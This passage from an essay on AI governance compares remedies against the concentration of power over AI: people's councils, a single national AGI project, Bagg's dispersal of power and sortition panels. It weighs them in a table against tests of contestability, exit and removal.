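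Members of a council can argue against its decisions, replace its delegates and leave, so in principle it passes all three tests. It may still develop the hidden leaders that Jo Freeman found in groups without formal ones. A bigger problem is that the people who most need protection from a decision are often outside the group that makes it. Benefit claimants could meet every week without gaining any power over the welfare office's software. The Lucas workers knew how to build the products they proposed, but they didn't own the factories. A council whose members were willing to strike could keep AI out of their own workplace, but it couldn't change what a billion people hear from their AI assistants.

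### One national project

Some people want to centralise AI development instead of distributing it more widely. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. A single project would bring the leading developers' staff and chips together under the government.

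Hadshar and Davidson weigh the idea of merging American AI projects into one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between American companies, which might give researchers more time to make AI safe. Guarding one set of weights might also be easier than guarding five. If such powerful technology is going to exist, elected officials have a better claim to control it than company founders do.

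But China might respond to a single project by speeding up, and the project would be a more attractive target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. Several companies can expose one another's failures, compete to sell their best models to the public, and refuse to help a leader who wants to break the law. Whoever controlled a single project would have systems that nobody else could match. They tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake, though they consider the effects on safety and security uncertain.

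The case against such a project looks even stronger when judged by the three tests. Nobody could switch to a rival. Secrecy would make decisions hard to contest; the original Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its full purpose only after he became president. Voters could still remove the president in charge, but they would have to decide without knowing what the project had done. A president with sole control of the most capable AI might also be hard to remove.

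Supporters could respond by proposing to give Congress its own inspectors and divide control of the system among several offices. Those safeguards would help, but they would all belong to one government, so a party that controlled both Congress and the presidency could weaken them together.

### Divided power or better procedures

In *The Dispersion of Power* (2024), the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that democrats put too much faith in procedures meant to turn citizens' opinions into policy. Wealthy and well-organised groups have more resources for learning how any new procedure works and using it to their advantage. He thinks democracy's main purpose should be to prevent capture, in which a group uses public power for its own benefit at everyone else's expense. This requires keeping power dispersed through competitive elections, but also by limiting great private fortunes and helping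 poorer people to organise, for example in unions.

His argument suggests that, for AI, whether a citizens' assembly perfectly represents public opinion matters less than whether any company or ministry could get its way regardless. A regulator with excellent rules would still face developers who know far more than it does and offer its staff much better jobs.

But dispersing power isn't enough if everyone who holds it wants the same thing, or if people without power can't organise. Medieval Iceland's chieftains held one another in check for centuries before a few families took over. Keeping power divided also requires enforced rules against monopolies, so Bagg's approach still needs a state with good procedures.

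In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), Bagg argues that people chosen by lot are better suited to overseeing officials than to making laws, because a narrow question about whether an official has abused a position gives lobbyists less room to manipulate them. A panel of such people could review the AI regulator's decisions, including decisions *not* to block a model. Its members would serve briefly and have no career in the industry to protect. However, they would need help from experts, who might well have worked for AI companies.

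The table compares the remedies from the point of view of someone whom a decision affects.

| Remedy | Can they contest a decision? | Can they leave? | Can they remove the decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal regulator | Yes, but companies can do it more easily | No | Indirectly, through elections |
| Limits agreed by companies | No | No | No |
| Open-weight models | Users can change their own copy | Users can, until they need a newer model | No |
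| More competing developers | Mostly by complaining | Users can switch | No |
| Public computing power | Through courts and representatives | Yes, if private services remain | Indirectly, through elections |
| People's councils | Members can | Members can | Members can |
| One national project | Hardly, if it is secret | No | Only through elections |

Oversight comes closest to answering the republican complaint, because it could give people an enforceable check on a company they can't avoid. It also protects people who never use AI from the influence of those who do, which more choice between assistants can't do. But it leaves the problem of the regulator's own power unsolved. The three bills would mostly protect people from accidents and attacks, so a republican would have to add rules about political influence and the government's own use of AI.

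Wider distribution addresses more of the anarchist complaint than public oversight does. People who run their own models don't have to ask an owner for access or an official for permission, and councils could decide how to use the models. But distribution doesn't change who owns the chips and factories needed to build the next model, and it does little to help someone with a stronger neighbour. An anarchist who also wanted to share out the chips would need a way to take them from their current owners and stop a new group from accumulating them.

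Oversight matters more than wider distribution for political equality, because citizens cannot opt out of an election that somebody else's AI has influenced. Distribution is still useful as a check on the overseers. A government that licensed only one obedient developer would find it harder to control what people learned if they could also run a model at the local university. The two remedies conflict most over models so dangerous that a single download could do great harm. Somebody has to be able to stop the publication of such models, and the same authority could block a model because it was politically inconvenient. Requiring public reasons and a prompt court hearing would make this abuse harder, though a court would struggle to judge the danger without access to the model and experts independent of the company and the regulator.
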